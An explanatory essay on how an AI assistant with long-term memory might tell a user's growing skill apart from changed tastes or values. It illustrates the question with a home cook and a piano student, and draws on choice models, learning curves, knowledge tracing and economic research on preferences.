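# Telling growing competence apart from shifting values in long-term user behavior

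## What the assistant sees and what may have changed

People use the same AI assistant for months or years, and their choices change over that time. Someone learning a language starts to skip the grammar notes, and someone who cooks starts to pick different recipes. The person may have become more competent, meaning better able to get what they want: their attempts are more likely to succeed, and they more reliably pick the option that serves them. Or they may now want something else. The change may also have other causes, some unrelated to the person. These explanations call for different kinds of help, and an assistant that stores what it has learned about a user acts on one of them, if only by default.

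*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how people's interactions with AI develop over time, points out that the common ways of training and testing language models assume fixed preferences, although a person's higher-level goals can shift over months of use. Products already operate over such periods. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 account of the memory in ChatGPT, mentions "multi-year time horizons" and describes a background process that rewrites stored notes as they go stale. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went. The date of the trip determines when to update that note, but no date shows when a note like "prefers quick dinners" stopped being true, or whether it ever was. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing preferences, explains that ordinary conversations do not reveal the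 underlying preferences, so the time and cause of a change remain unknown.

### One cook, seven explanations

Ana cooks with an assistant. She tells it what is in the fridge, picks one of the dishes it suggests, and asks it questions while she cooks. In January she almost always picks quick dishes, but by August she mostly picks slow, difficult ones. The assistant has a record of every choice in between, but Ana has never said why her choices changed. At least seven things could explain the change.

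- Skill: Ana always wanted the slow dishes, and after months of practice she can bring them off.
- New information: Ana found out that a stew needs her attention for only a small part of the time it spends in the oven.
- Taste or value: Ana has come to enjoy long-cooked food, or has come to care about cooking with patience for its own sake.
- Circumstances: Ana's new job leaves her evenings free and pays for a better oven.
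- A change in the tool: an update moved slow recipes to the top of the suggestions, and Ana still takes the first one that looks good.
- The assistant's own influence: the assistant kept proposing and praising ambitious cooking until Ana came round to it.
- Chance: Ana picks partly on a whim, and her whims happened to run one way in January and the other way in August.

Saying that Ana's preferences changed does little to separate the seven stories, because it is true in most of them. A preference is a ranking of options, and it may rest on beliefs and skill as well as on what the person ultimately cares about. A belief is what a person takes to be true about the options, and it can change while skill and wants stay the same. Taste is what a person enjoys or finds good to experience. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would stand by on reflection. Ana's ranking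 of quick and slow dishes can reverse because her beliefs, tastes or values changed, or because she got better at cooking.

Real cooks weigh most of these things. *Motives for dish choices during home meal preparation* (Ducrot, Méjean and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey in which about 51,600 French adults rated how much each of 27 considerations mattered when they chose a dish to cook, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). On weekdays the preferences of the cook and the family averaged 4.19, available time 3.87, cooking skills and the price of ingredients 3.57 each, equipment 3.43, and "recipes I come across" 2.77. The researchers then grouped items whose ratings rose and fell together. Skill was grouped with time, tiredness, hunger and whatever was in the fridge, which they labelled constraints, while what people wanted to eat was in a separate group, labelled pleasure.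 So people can tell what they can manage from what they would like, at least when asked, but a log of the dishes they chose doesn't record which of these considerations led to each choice.

The same survey found that constraints mattered more than pleasure on weekdays (3.77 against 3.42) but slightly less at weekends (3.54 against 3.61). People's skills and values don't change between Friday and Saturday. August is a holiday month in much of Europe, and if Ana had more free days then, her record could shift without any change in her. *Culinary and Gastronomic Practices during the Periods of Restrictions on Movement*, a study in the Spanish province of Alicante, found the same effect on a larger scale. During the 2020 lockdown, the median answer went from cooking a few days a week to cooking every day, and from under an hour a day to between one and three hours. Available time was the leading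 reason, at 82%. An assistant that saw only the increase in cooking could easily have mistaken it for a new passion.

A separate line of research addresses the new-information explanation. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) starts from the idea that an action that looks poor may be close to the best one available, given the person's mistaken beliefs about how things work. Its method estimates both those beliefs and the person's goal from behavior. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this identified what people were trying to do more accurately. If Ana believed in January that a stew needs stirring all evening, it made sense for her to avoid stews, and her avoidance is weak evidence of whether she likes them.

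Influence differs from the other items on the list because it works through them. The assistant may have taught Ana to cook, told her something true about stews, or influenced what she wants. A change in skill or wants that would not have happened without the assistant is called an induced change. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and video sites, raise the same issue. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when a system treats its users' preferences as fixed even though its recommendations change them.

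The causes also tend to occur together, so two or three of the seven stories may well be true of Ana at once. Among the French cooks, those who rated their own skills as high had 1.87 times the odds of counting pleasure as important than those who rated them as low, after adjustment for age, income, enjoyment of cooking and several other factors. That compares different people at one moment, so it cannot show which came first. *Cooking, Food Agency and Pro-Health Behavior* (Trubek, Belarmino and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on home cooking, reports that skill and confidence work together, and that confidence may result from frequent cooking as well as cause it.

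### The choice model

A choice model is a formula that turns wants, success chances and choice consistency into the probability of each choice. Suppose Ana has one quick dish and one slow dish to choose between. The probability that she picks the slow one is

P(slow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(pV − c)))

The innermost part, pV − c, is the difference between what the slow dish and the quick dish are worth to Ana. The letter p is her chance of success with the slow dish, from 0 (it always fails) to 1 (it always works). V is what a success is worth to her, including everything from the flavor to the satisfaction of having made it. If a failure is worth nothing, pV is what the slow dish is worth to her on average over many attempts. The letter c is the worth of the quick dish, which the model treats as certain. The difference is positive if the slow dish is the better choice for her and negative if the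 quick one is.

β (beta) is choice consistency, or how strongly a person's choices follow their own ranking. It multiplies the gap, so when β is zero, the gap has no effect and Ana chooses at random. As β grows, she gets closer to picking the dish she ranks higher every time.

The rest of the formula turns the gap, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the gap is zero, exp(0) is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), an even chance. When the slow dish is far better, the exp term gets close to 0 and the probability gets close to 1, and when the slow dish is far worse, the term becomes very large and the probability gets close to 0.

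One thing follows straight away. Greater consistency alone cannot explain Ana's record. If p, V and c stay put, a larger β only pushes her further toward whichever dish was already the better one for her, and a smaller β only brings her back toward an even split. Neither takes her from almost always quick to mostly slow. To cross the halfway line the gap has to change sign, so p, V or c must have moved. (This assumes that the formula fits her, that the assistant offers the same sort of menu throughout, and that the record is long enough to rule out luck.)

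The formula is used in two fields, which give β different meanings. In machine learning it is called Boltzmann rationality, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes as the standard model of human decision-making. There β describes the person, and a low value means they choose erratically. Economists derive the same formula differently. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* starts with a person who acts whenever the net benefit is positive, but the researcher can see only part of that benefit. If the hidden part follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability that the total benefit is positive is given by exactly this kind of formula. On that interpretation, Ana may be perfectly consistent, and her choices look random only because the assistant can't see how tired she is or what leftovers are in the fridge. The French cooks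 rated both of those factors above their own cooking skills on weekdays.

The model's simplifications are a poor fit for someone who is learning. It takes p to be Ana's real chance of success, but she acts on the chance she thinks she has. It also treats her lapses as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* objects that standard practice fixes β at one value and so treats systematic bias as noise. A beginner's mistakes tend to be systematic, and β should rise as they fade. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the formula is convenient but argues that accurate inference about people's values needs richer models of limited rationality. The model is still the right place to start, because it uses separate variables for what Ana can do and what she wants.

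### What data could settle

Models that infer what a person wants from their behavior represent those wants numerically, as a reward function. In Ana's formula, V and c play this role. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing techniques for making AI act on human preferences rely on a single reward function that never changes. The paper instead lets the reward function vary with the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions together. That suits the paper's question, which is whose wants an AI should serve when wants change, but Ana's case requires separating beliefs from wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is more relevant here because it divides a person into a reward function and a "planner", which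 is everything that leads from wants to actions, including the person's shortcomings.

Whether data can recover such a division is a question of identification. An explanation is identified if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would single it out. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, requires that different values of the unknown imply different distributions of the observable data. If two explanations predict the same choices in the same proportions, more months of watching will not tell them apart. Lewbel traces the textbook case to the economist Philip Wright, who in 1915 looked at figures for pig iron that seemed to show demand rising with price. The figures actually traced the supply curve, because the demand curve had been shifting.

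Some failures of identification are harmless. Train observes that utility, the economist's measure of worth, has no natural scale, so doubling V and c and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that nobody can estimate β without a calibration reward function, that is, some already known wants to measure the choices against. An assistant can plan dinner without a unit of utility. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because every reward function that fits the data may lead to the same outcome. The ambiguity matters in Ana's case, though, because her skill and the worth of a success affect her choice only through the product pV. A rise in one can therefore look just like a rise in the other, and the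 assistant should respond to the two differently.

### What help each explanation calls for

| What changed | Where it enters the formula | What January's records are worth now | Help that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | p, perhaps β | Still show what she wants | Drop the beginner's support |
| Information | Her estimate of p, V or c | Sound on what she cares about, stale on her ranking of dishes | Look for other mistaken beliefs and correct them |
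| Taste or value | V or c | Expired on this point | Learn her wants afresh |
| Circumstances | p (the oven), c (the free evening) | Good again if the old circumstances return | Keep them, and note the conditions they came from |
| The tool | The menu, outside the formula | As good as before, but not comparable with August's | Leave her profile alone |
| The assistant's influence | p, V or c | The best evidence of what she wanted before the push | Find out whether she welcomes the change |
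| Chance | Nowhere | Unchanged | Wait |

The first and third rows matter most. If only Ana's skill grew, she wants in August what she wanted in January, and the old records are still good evidence of it if the assistant accounts for her old success rate. She passed over slow dishes because hers tended to fail, so a stored note that she likes quick food was wrong from the start. The support, however, is now out of date: the reminders about browning the meat, the warnings, and the habit of suggesting a shortcut.

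If Ana's values changed, those records are out of date, but she may need the support more than before. In that case she is attempting difficult dishes with the skills she had in January, and an assistant that mistakes her new choices for mastery will withdraw its help just as she starts to need it. If the assistant guesses wrong about whether the records still apply, it either holds her to preferences she no longer has or treats a real change as a mistake to correct.

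The assistant can also mislead itself by influencing some of the behavior it learns from. When it suggests a slow dish and Ana accepts, it records that she likes slow dishes and uses that record to make its next suggestion. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that she liked slow dishes before the assistant suggested them.

The assistant could ask Ana, and often it should. She can probably say whether she has a new oven or a new job, but in August she may not know whether her preferences are passing or enduring. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) asks how a system can distinguish the two when a user is exploring a new hobby.

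## Competence and how its growth is measured

Ana's competence has three parts. The first is execution, her chance of succeeding with a dish she attempts (p in the choice model). The second is knowledge of the options, or how accurately she judges what each dish demands and how it will turn out when she cooks it. The third is reliability of choice, or how consistently she picks the dish that serves her best.

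These parts can grow separately, and growth in one can do harm while another lags. For example, a rise in choice consistency (β) is a gain in competence only if the person ranks the options correctly. Suppose that a good stew is worth 10 to Ana, a quick dish is worth 5, and she would succeed at the stew eight times in ten. The stew is then worth 8 to her on average, so she should make it. But she believes she would succeed only three times in ten, so she values it at 3. With β at 1, she picks the stew 12% of the time. If β rises to 2, that falls to 2%, because she follows her mistaken ranking more consistently. If she instead corrects the belief and β stays at 1, she picks the stew 95% of the time.

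Confidence, unlike competence, is Ana's own estimate of p, and in this example it was far too low. Habit can look like reliability. If Ana makes the same risotto every Friday, her record looks very consistent, but she may have stopped comparing the risotto with anything else. Speed is part of competence if she wants dinner on the table by seven, but it is irrelevant if she wants a long evening at the stove.

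### Practice curves

Speed is easy to time, though, and psychologists have plotted it against practice for more than a century. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, compare the two formulas at the center of the debate:

Power law: T = A + B × N^(−r)

Exponential law: T = A + B × e^(−rN)

T is the average time a task takes after N rounds of practice. A is the best time the person could ever reach, B is the time practice can remove, and r is the learning rate.

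Suppose Ana takes 30 minutes to prepare the vegetables for a stew and could, with endless practice, get down to 10, so she has 20 minutes left to remove. On an exponential curve, she removes a fixed share of the remainder each session, so with r at 0.1 the remainder halves about every seven sessions. On a power curve, that share shrinks as she practices. With r at 0.5, the remainder halves between the first session and the fourth, again by the sixteenth, and again by the sixty-fourth.

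In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks from motor skills to problem solving, and the power law fitted better in all 15. They reported that plotting the logarithm of time against the logarithm of the trial number gives a straight line, "more or less" (quoted in *Seer*, 2026). The result became known as the power law of practice, and a generation of learning theories started from it.

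But Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each data set across its participants. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to each person separately in 2000, using 17 data sets, an exponential fit better than a power law for most people. The averaging had helped produce the power law. As Evans and colleagues explain, everyone contributes to the early gains in the average, but only the slow learners are still improving later.

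The effect appears with just two cooks who each start with 20 minutes to remove. One halves the remainder every session and the other every eight sessions, so both follow exact exponentials. Their average remainder drops by 29% in the first session but by only 9% in the ninth. The average looks like a person who is running out of capacity to learn, although each cook's remainder keeps shrinking at a constant rate. *Snoddy (1926) revisited* reran the mirror-tracing task behind one of the earliest power-law claims, with 16 adults over five consecutive days, and also found that an exponential fitted individuals best.

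If an assistant with many users bases its idea of normal progress on the average user, it will overestimate how much Ana's improvement will slow. When she keeps improving, it may look for another explanation, such as a new passion for cooking. It needs to track within-person change, the difference between the same person's earlier and later behavior.

The exponential has a problem too, because both formulas imply that improvement is fastest at the start, and sometimes it isn't. In one task, people check sums like F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F. On some sums, they stay slow for a long time and then suddenly become fast, which fits a switch from counting to remembering. Evans and colleagues added a delay to each formula, so that learning can go slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the tasks they analyzed. So a sudden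 break in Ana's record doesn't prove that she changed her mind, since competence can also jump.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often the learner meets each kind of situation. The curve is exponential when all kinds are equally common and follows a power law when there is a long tail of rare ones. If that is right, switching from cooking the same five dishes to trying a new one every week would change the shape of Ana's curve, even if she learned from each situation exactly as before.

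### Ability minus difficulty

A practice curve treats every trial as the same task, which suits a laboratory better than a kitchen. Item response theory, a body of statistics developed for scoring tests, gives each task its own difficulty. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, use a version close to the simplest one, the Rasch model:

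P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − d)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and α (alpha) sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the difference between them. If α is 1, a person succeeds 50% of the time when their ability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Suppose Ana's ability rises from 0 in January to 1 in August, while the typical difficulty of her dishes rises from −1 to 2. Her success rate falls from 73% to 27%. She has become a better cook but fails far more often, so an assistant that only counted failures would wrongly conclude that she had become a worse one.

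This formula has the same form as the choice model, with α in place of β and ability minus difficulty in place of pV − c. The ones and zeros are right and wrong answers in a test, and slow and quick dishes in Ana's log. Either formula can be fitted to either set of data, so whether the result describes an ability or a want depends on what the analyst took a one to mean.

### Tracing a skill over time

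Item response theory in its basic form gives a snapshot. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for a tutor that taught programming, follows a skill from one attempt to the next. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page, describes it as still the most widely used tracing algorithm at scale. The model assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and that the tutor sees only right and wrong answers. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a paper on a data set for this kind of work, lists its four parameters. With example values, they are:

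- Prior mastery, 0.30: the chance that the learner has the skill at the outset.
- Learning rate, 0.10: the chance that a learner who lacks the skill picks it up at any one attempt.
- Slip, 0.10: the chance that a learner who has the skill gets the answer wrong anyway.
- Guess, 0.20: the chance that a learner who lacks the skill gets the answer right anyway.

Imagine the assistant is teaching Ana to make a French omelette, which should come out pale. The assistant scores a pale omelette as correct and a browned one as wrong.

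Her first omelette is pale. The probability that she has the skill and didn't slip is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that she lacks it and got lucky is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The chance that she has the skill is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66. She may also have learned something from the attempt, so the model adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the probability of mastery to 0.69.

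Her second omelette is brown. Either she has the skill and slipped (0.69 × 0.10 = 0.069), or she lacks it and didn't get lucky (0.31 × 0.80 = 0.248). The chance that she has the skill drops to about 0.22, and the allowance for learning then raises it to 0.30, where it began.

If the pan was too hot, that's a reasonable estimate. But if Ana has decided that she likes her omelettes browned, and browned this one on purpose, the assistant's chart shows a new preference as lost skill. None of the four parameters allows for forgetting, so the lower estimate has to come from reinterpreting her earlier omelettes. On these numbers, there is now a 79% chance that the first one was a fluke. The assistant would start over and teach her to make pale omelettes again.

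The opposite error is also possible. If Ana had always browned her omelettes by choice and then come to prefer pale ones, the same model would have classified the change as learning.

### What language models have changed

From 2015 on, researchers replaced the four parameters with neural networks that look for patterns in a student's whole sequence of answers, an approach called deep knowledge tracing. These networks usually received only labels for the question, its topic, and whether the answer was right. *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on simulated students, dates the use of question text and dialogue as inputs to 2024 and later.

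The text of a question can help a great deal in predicting whether a student will answer it correctly. Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, trained small language models on mathematics questions and answers from a data set of about 40,000 students. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is guessing). Their best model reached 90%, against 73% for the best earlier tracing models. When they removed the question text and left only identification numbers, their model's score fell to 77%.

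Simply asking a language model to predict a student's answers works much less well. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, gave several language models a student's history and asked whether the next answer would be right. The best was 66.5% accurate, the same as predicting from how often students in general answer each question correctly. Specialized tracing models, with under a million parameters each, reached about 73%. The language models tested were small and cheap, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, found that their language model's estimates of mastery sometimes moved in the wrong direction after an answer, a more worrying fault that extra training on student data did not fully fix. Norris and colleagues'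 success shows that such training can work, but a general-purpose assistant that forms an impression of a user's skill from chat history has had no training of that kind.

The work on conversation is the most relevant to an assistant like Ana's. Huang and colleagues had a language model read a tutoring dialogue and measured how strongly it favored "good" over "bad" as a description of the student, and "hard" over "easy" for the tutor's next question. They used these two numbers as ability and difficulty in the formula above. The gain in accuracy over the previous best method was tiny (AUC of 65.3% against 64.9% on one data set, 76.6% against 76.0% on the other), but a teacher can inspect the two numbers, which was much of the aim.

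Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that only 20 explicitly modeled the learner's state. In 14 of those, the estimate of that state influenced what the tutor did next. They also point out that a learner's goals can't be inferred from mastery alone.

### The missing answer key

Tracing models still need an answer key, even with better networks and richer text. Huang and colleagues trained on turns that a language model had labeled correct or incorrect. *StudentSim* describes some tracing models that go further and predict which wrong option a student will choose. The wrong option can be evidence of what the student believes. For example, a pupil who prices three pencils at "0.75p" probably has the arithmetic right and the notation wrong. Even in these cases, the question has a known right answer.

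Grading with an answer key assumes that the person's goal is known and fixed. By convention, a mathematics teacher can assume that a pupil is trying to find the price of pencils, this week and next, even if the pupil doesn't care about it. There is no such convention when Ana chooses between a stew and a stir-fry. The assistant would have to work out what counts as a good choice for her, mainly from the same choices it wants to grade. Research on recommender systems does estimate people's hidden levels of experience from their reviews without any right answers, but it uses the tastes of other users as its standard.

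Even with a perfect answer key, a pupil's preferences can affect their score. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, knowledge tracing systems usually count only the first attempt at each item and treat a request for help as a wrong answer. A pupil who could solve the problem but would rather see a hint first therefore scores the same as one who can't solve it.

Some outcomes are failures on almost any goal. If Ana's sauce splits and she throws it away, the assistant can count that as a failure without knowing what she values. Such outcomes, which include burnt pans and abandoned dinners, provide a partial answer key for how well she carries out a dish. The key doesn't cover browned omelettes, since some people want them browned, and it doesn't help in judging whether the stew was the right thing to make.

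### The usual marks of skill growth

Without an answer key, an assistant might rely on the outward signs of growing skill. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, who built tutoring systems around a theory of how people acquire skills, expect practice to make performance "smoother, more rapid, and less errorful". Teachers also look for transfer, where practice on one task improves performance on similar ones, and for decay when practice stops. These signs are decent evidence in a classroom, but any of them can mislead an assistant that is helping someone cook.

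People make fewer errors as they improve, but also when they switch to easier tasks or when an assistant prevents their mistakes. Schools account for assistance by testing students without help. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high-school trial in which students whose practice sequence adapted to them did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. Ana has no comparable test of her unassisted skill, because she never takes an exam and the assistant is present every time she cooks.

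Time is no more reliable as a measure of competence. Ana's preparation would get faster immediately if she stopped caring whether the carrots matched. Skill can also grow while times get worse. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed people through long practice at a simple assembly task and traced a slump to a mismatch between their level of skill and their work surroundings. Someone whose skill has outgrown the layout of a workbench or kitchen may slow down until they rearrange it.

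Transfer seems more promising as a measure of skill, but only if the assistant can recognize success in new categories, which again requires a key. A cook who has learned to control heat should do better with both stews and caramel. Changed values can also spread across categories. If Ana has come to care about patient cooking for its own sake, she will start baking bread and making stock, and her log will show slow dishes in more categories whether or not her skill has grown.

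Experimenters study how skill decays by bringing people back after a break. The participants in *Snoddy (1926) revisited* returned a week after their five days of practice and again after a month. An assistant can watch for the same decay when a user goes away for the summer. But enthusiasm can also fade during a break, and people can lose skill without a break if the assistant does the difficult parts for them. If Ana comes home in September and goes back to quick dishes, she may be out of practice or may have lost interest in stews.

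## Change of taste and change of value

Ana may have moved from quick dishes to slow ones because she found a new way to get something she already wanted, or because her beliefs, tastes or values changed. Asking what would make her return to quick dishes is one way to tell these four explanations apart.

Suppose Ana makes stew as a means to something she has always wanted, which is to eat well on little money. Stew now serves that purpose because she has learned to make cheap cuts of meat tender. If a shop next door began selling equally good stew at the same price, she would stop making her own. A change that comes from a new belief depends instead on information. If Ana switched to stew because she learned that it needs little attention in the oven, she would have switched in January had someone told her then, and she would switch back if it turned out to be false.

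To test whether Ana's taste has changed, have her eat food that someone else cooked, so that her own skill doesn't affect the result. If she enjoys her neighbor's stew more in August than she enjoyed the same stew in January, her taste has changed. If she has come to value patient cooking for its own sake, she will keep it up even through a run of evenings when she doesn't enjoy it. She would also think it a loss if she ever stopped caring about it, whereas someone who only enjoys stew can imagine losing the taste for it without regret.

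An assistant could run few of these tests, but they give the four descriptions different meanings. The descriptions are harder to apply to someone like Leo, a piano student. In September Leo can't stand Schoenberg's piano pieces, and by June he plays them by choice. He may need a modern work for an audition and plan to drop Schoenberg the day after. He may have believed the notes were in no particular order until a teacher showed him the pattern. He may simply enjoy the sound now. Or he may have come to care about music that asks a lot of its listeners, and would stick with it through a month when he enjoyed none of it.

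The test for taste doesn't work for Leo, because nobody can do his listening for him the way Ana's neighbor can cook her a stew. In September he heard unrelated notes, and in June he hears a phrase come back upside down. Hearing that is a skill a teacher could check. It also gives him a true belief about the piece, which he began to enjoy at the same time.

Leo has an acquired taste, a liking that appears only after experience with a kind of thing. Large collections of beer ratings show such tastes too. The term doesn't specify a cause. Experience may have revealed a liking that was already there or created a new one. It may also have trained Leo's ear, so that he heard more in the music to like. Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains acquired tastes in music in roughly this way.

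### Fixed tastes and growing know-how

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. They look for the causes of changes in behavior in prices and incomes, both defined very broadly. In their account, a household is like a small factory that combines the goods it buys with time and skill to produce what its members really want, such as a good dinner or an evening of music.

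Their main example starts from a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write the production of music appreciation as

M = f(t, S)

M is the amount of appreciation a person gets, t is the time spent on music, and S is "music capital", the training and experience that make listening rewarding. Past appreciation adds to S, and as S grows, an hour of listening produces more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. The time needed per unit is called a shadow price because it isn't charged in a market.

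Suppose an hour of listening gives Leo one unit of appreciation in September and four in June. If his time is worth $20 an hour, the price of a unit has dropped from $20 to $5. He consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, and he need not have changed how he ranks it against everything else in life.

His hours at the piano could rise or fall. He needs twice as many hours if the lower price makes him want eight times as much appreciation, but half as many if it makes him want only twice as much. Listening time is therefore more likely to grow with experience when demand responds strongly to price, which Stigler and Becker expected to surprise many readers.

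They use "taste" to mean how a person ranks things like appreciation, which underlie the choice of particular pieces to play. If a taste is instead what a person enjoys, then Leo's taste did change, and their theory offers an explanation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "taste" means. They also make a bolder claim, that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) later extended the approach by adding stocks of personal capital, which past experiences build up, and social capital, which comes from other people's influence.

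One objection is that the theory rules nothing out, because it can redescribe any change as a change in know-how. Callahan (2001), in an article that borrows the 1977 paper's title, complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence" by filing them under consumption capital. Suppose Leo got the same score on the same listening test in September and June, yet came to love Schoenberg anyway. Under the theory, he could have gained some capital that the test missed. If he later went off Schoenberg, he could have lost capital. Stigler and Becker already explain heroin addiction this way: using the drug destroys "euphoric capital", so the addict may take more and more for less and less euphoria. They can also explain the effect of advertising, because they count knowledge as an input whether it is "real or fancied", and a false belief can then make a product seem cheaper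 in the theory's sense. If the only evidence for the capital is the behavior it is meant to explain, no behavior can count against the explanation.

Stigler and Becker concede some of this. They grant that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and even call it trivial, because it amounts to advising economists to apply standard economics as widely as they can. They argue that it should be judged by its predictions. The prediction about listening time can be tested, since economists can estimate how demand responds to price from what happens when prices change, and then check whether hours rise where they should. This answers the objection for a large market with good price data, but it does little for an assistant with one user's record, which contains no measure of the user's capital and no price changes. An assistant that assumes fixed tastes in that case has ruled out a change in values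 before looking at the evidence.

It is still good advice to check whether someone has gained skill before concluding that their taste has changed, provided that one is willing to find that they haven't.

### Preferences that experience reveals

Stigler and Becker assume that consumers know what they want from the start. The economist Charles Plott dropped that assumption in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have coherent preferences but need practice and feedback before they can act on them. Their early choices are impulsive and partly random. With experience, their choices come to reflect what they want, and later they also take into account that other people choose sensibly too. If this is true of Ana, she already liked long-cooked food in January but didn't know it. The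 researchers behind the music experiments described in Research Features take the same view of unfamiliar styles. They think listeners already have preferences for these styles but discover them only through repeated listening.

The best-known field evidence comes from economist John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), which studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. At a sports-card show, List randomly gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia for filling in a survey, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of them should therefore have received the item they liked less, whichever item was more popular, and swapped it.

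Of the 74 professional dealers, 45% swapped, close to the prediction, compared with only 23% of the 74 ordinary visitors. Visitors who made at least six trades a month swapped at about the same rate as the dealers (47%), while only 7% of those who traded less often swapped. People who part with things easily might trade more, so List also ran a test to separate the effect of experience from this self-selection, and concluded that experience played a significant role.

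This supports Plott in one respect, because inexperienced people acted on something other than a settled preference for one item. But it does not show what the experienced traders had learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself. They suspected that uncertainty about trading mattered more, and found that people who had to give up their items in practice rounds were no longer reluctant to swap afterwards.

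If that also explains List's result, the frequent traders had become more competent at trading without learning anything about their taste in memorabilia. In a record of their choices, an apparent preference for keeping whatever they had would still fade over the years, and an analyst with only that record could easily mistake this for a change in what they liked.

Discovery is also limited. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) starts from the fact that trying something new means giving up something familiar. People will try fewer new things if they are impatient, have low incomes or dislike risk, or if the goods are rare or expensive. People's choices eventually settle, but possibly on the wrong things. Their remaining mistakes should also tend to be pessimistic. Ana will cook a dish she wrongly expects to love and find out she was wrong, but she won't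 find out about a dish she wrongly expects to hate, because she never cooks it.

*Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which the researchers invented a set of goods and fixed how much each was worth to the participants, who began with guesses about these values. The researchers could therefore check what participants learned against their true preferences. Participants learned most but not all of their preferences, reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds, and tried fewer new goods over time.

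A long, steady record of quick dishes is weak evidence that Ana would dislike slow ones, because she could have stopped experimenting in her second week. Her first stew in April might then look like a sudden change of taste when it was only a late experiment that went well.

### Preferences that people construct

Plott's hypothesis assumes that people already have preferences to discover. Many psychologists hold instead that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this with irrelevant numbers in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003).

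They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The choices were real because a random device could turn either answer into an actual purchase. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

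Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Although they seem to have had little idea what the items were worth to them, they knew which they preferred.

If experience reveals a true value, these differences should shrink as people get to know the product. Ariely and colleagues tested this with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people can hear before they put a price on listening to it. They played it to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept in each of nine rounds, with noises of different lengths. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had started with 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more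 when the noise was longer, but the gap between them did not shrink over the nine rounds.

Bidding against other people didn't remove the effect of the starting number either. In auctions with groups of six to eight, the bids within each group drew closer together, but around that group's own arbitrary level. Participants earned an average of 8 cents per noise after a low starting number and 59 cents after a high one.

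The order of the starting numbers mattered too. In another experiment, one group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, each with a different noise, and another group saw the same amounts in reverse. At the third noise, the group that started at 10 cents had just seen 90, but still asked for less than the other group (45 cents against 63). Their first answers had apparently set a precedent for the later ones. If cooking preferences form the same way, Ana's consistency since her first stew doesn't prove that the stew reflected a preference she already had.

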